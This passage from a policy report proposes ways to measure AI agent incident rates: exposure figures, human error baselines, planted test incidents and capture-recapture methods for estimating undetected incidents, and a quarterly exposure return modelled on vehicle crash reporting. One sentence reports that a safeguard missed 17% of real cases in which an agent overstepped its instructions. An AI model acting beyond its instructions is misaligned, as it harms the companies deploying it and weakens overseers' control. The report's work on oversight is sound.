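The researchers have medium confidence that the number of harmful conversations rose while the share of conversations that went wrong fell. They put the probability that exposure rose and harm per conversation fell at about 59%, allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates.

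The share with a harmful reply is weaker evidence than it appears in the table. Mengesha and colleagues estimated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying their estimate of the total number of relevant conversations by failure rates from OpenAI's tests. The fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes entirely from those tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, and from the assumption that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. The method still shows which figures a regulator should ask for.

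Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate when the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100. They couldn't classify the trends in cyberattacks or deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported and attackers don't disclose how often they try. Criminal use of agents will have the same problem under any reporting law.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes an insurance system for agents, finds that its index of AI use is rising substantially faster than its index of incidents. This is mildly encouraging, but there are only three annual data points, the incident index mixes near misses with real harm, and most of the usage data concern consumer products rather than companies' agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) doesn't calculate a rate, and warns that its counts reflect who publishes. A single independent research site supplies the largest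 share of its records.

### Comparing agents with people

Six payment incidents per million could be good or bad, depending on how often people make the same mistake. Police records provide a human benchmark for robotaxis, but most office work has no equivalent. Few companies count the emails their staff send to the wrong person, and those that do have little reason to publish the number.

Even when a company keeps good records, its agents and staff may not be doing the same work, so their error rates may not be comparable. Managers might give an agent the routine invoices and leave the confusing ones to experienced staff, which would make the agent look better. People also check much of what agents do, so the agents' error rates describe the agent and its supervisor together. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on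 complex ones, though it thinks its method overstates human involvement.

Hours are an especially poor unit for comparing an agent's accuracy with a person's. Suppose a clerk processes 30 invoices an hour and gets one in 1,000 wrong, while an agent processes 900 an hour and gets one in 2,000 wrong. The agent is more accurate, with half as many errors per invoice, but it makes 15 times as many errors per hour. The hourly rate is still useful for deciding how quickly somebody must be able to stop the agent.

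Some harms have no good human equivalent. Many agents may run on the same model, so one faulty update can cause the same mistake at thousands of companies on the same day. An average human error rate can't show how dangerous that is.

The best baselines would come from companies that record their staff's errors before introducing an agent, or that randomly assign similar jobs to staff and agents for a few months. Both methods need large samples when errors are rare. If staff misdirect ten payments per million, the rule of three implies that an agent would have to make about 300,000 payments without misdirecting any to show with 95% confidence that it does better. Companies should start soon, because once nearly everyone uses agents for a job, too few people will be doing it to measure the human error rate.

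### Estimating how many incidents go unnoticed

Better detection can raise an agent's reported incident rate even as the agent gets safer. Suppose Y's ten reported incidents were a quarter of the 40 that happened. The next year, its maker fixes a fault, which cuts the actual number to 30, and installs monitoring that catches 80% of them, so it reports 24. If the amount of use stays the same, the actual rate falls by a quarter, but the reported rate rises from 0.5 to 1.2 per million outside actions.

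A regulator can correct for this only if it knows what share of incidents the company detects. Planting harmless test incidents is one way to estimate that share. For example, a company could arrange 200 faulty payments between dummy accounts over a quarter, without warning the staff who monitor the agent. If the staff caught 140, the detection rate would be 70%, and 28 reported incidents would imply about 40 real ones. Uncertainty about the detection rate alone would give a range of roughly 37 to 44 real incidents.

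Planted incidents show how well monitoring catches the kinds of mistake that testers thought to plant. Real failures may be subtler, so the true detection rate is probably lower. If a company has real examples, testing on those is better. For example, Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that an Anthropic safeguard missed 17% of real actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions.

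Auditors could also review ordinary tasks, but a purely random sample would have to be very large to catch rare harms. If there were 40 real incidents in 5 million tasks, auditors would have to read about 1.25 million tasks to find ten. They would do better to focus on tasks with irreversible actions, user complaints or borderline monitoring scores, and add a small random sample of the rest. As long as they know what fraction of each group they read, they can still estimate the total number of incidents.

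Another check is to compare two sources. Suppose automated monitoring finds 30 incidents and customers report 20, with 12 appearing in both lists. Monitoring found 12 of the 20 incidents that customers reported, or 60%. If the two sources are independent, the 30 incidents found by monitoring are about 60% of the total, which suggests 50 incidents, including 12 that neither source found. Serious incidents are more likely to appear in both lists, which makes this estimate too low. Sidhu and colleagues point out that no single organisation can see every sign of harm, so a regulator that holds reports from providers, deployers and tool operators is well placed to match them.

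### A periodic exposure return

Regulators could collect all this in an exposure return, a regular statement of how much a company's agents did. No law requires one for agents, and the design here is an inference from the cases. Companies would file it every quarter, separately from incident reports, whether or not they had any incidents. Part of a retailer's return might look like this:

| Model version | Permission | Human approval | Tasks | Agent-hours | Outside actions |
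|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | Edit stock records | No | 900,000 | 60,000 | 3.1 million |
| 4.1 | Pay suppliers | Yes | 70,000 | 4,000 | 70,000 |
| 4.2 | Edit stock records | No | 120,000 | 6,000 | 400,000 |

The return would also state how many reportable incidents the company knew of (even if none), the results of any detection tests, and any change in how the company counts. Without a record of counting changes, analysts could mistake a new counting method for a sudden rise in tasks.

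The deployer should normally file the exposure figures, because it knows the agent's setting and permissions. A company that sells a finished agent could file for its small customers, and the regulator could survey a random sample of other small deployers instead of requiring all of them to file. Model providers would report their own totals as a check, but analysts would have to avoid adding these to the deployers' figures, since both cover the same work. For open-weight models, the figures would have to come from hosting companies and deployers.

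Categories should depend on what a tool can do rather than on someone's opinion of each action. In Stein's study, human reviewers agreed with a language model 81% of the time on whether a tool reads, analyses or acts. If companies classified tools themselves and disagreed as often, the differences in classification could obscure real differences in safety. A shared list of common tools and their categories would prevent much of this disagreement.

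Companies will object that usage figures are commercially sensitive, and the detailed ones are. A competitor could learn from the retailer's return how quickly it was replacing its purchasing staff. The regulator could keep the detailed figures confidential and publish industry totals each quarter, leaving out any category that one company dominates. But outsiders could check Waymo's safety record only because it published its mileage, so each large provider's yearly totals should become public after a delay. NHTSA avoids some arguments about secrecy by specifying in advance which fields of a crash report a company may claim are confidential.

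Audits should look mainly for overstated use, since that lowers the reported incident rate. Token bills are a rough check on whether an agent did as much work as its deployer says. Payment companies and other operators of the tools an agent uses can provide a better check from their own records. If a deployer declares 20 million payments and its payment company recorded 12 million, the true incident rate is two-thirds higher than the rate calculated from the declared number.

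### Is it worth the work?

NHTSA refused to collect mileage because doing so would change the focus of crash reporting and make reporting more burdensome. Collecting usage figures in a separate filing would largely address the concern about focus, since incident investigators would keep the same form and statisticians could handle the usage figures. California already collects mileage separately from crash reports for companies testing autonomous vehicles, which file their total mileage once a year, as Abraham and colleagues describe.

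Requiring mileage returns would add a modest burden. NHTSA estimates that crash reporting takes 110 companies 19,208 hours a year, or about 175 hours each. If each company spent ten hours preparing a quarterly mileage return, the total would rise by 4,400 hours a year, or 23%. That would be well below the 31,319 hours NHTSA estimated for the previous version of its rules. Unlike the number of incident reports, the number of returns doesn't rise when a product is popular or often goes wrong.

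Measuring exposure could cost more for AI agents than for cars at first, because companies would have to agree on categories and change their software to count by them. After that, it should cost less than for cars with poor data links, because agents act through software that can record every action.

NHTSA also says it can request mileage during an investigation. Waiting until then to request action counts works less well for agents, because some harms appear late, and companies may have deleted the detailed logs by then. Nobody could then reconstruct how many similar actions the agent took at the time. Companies could instead keep a running total of actions, which takes almost no storage and reveals nothing about individual users.

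A regulator could start by counting three kinds of action: payments, permanent deletions and code changes in live systems. That would leave out many harms but would be better than waiting for a complete scheme. Abraham and colleagues had records of autonomous vehicle incidents going back to 2014 but mileage only from December 2020, so they had to use raw counts for the earlier years.
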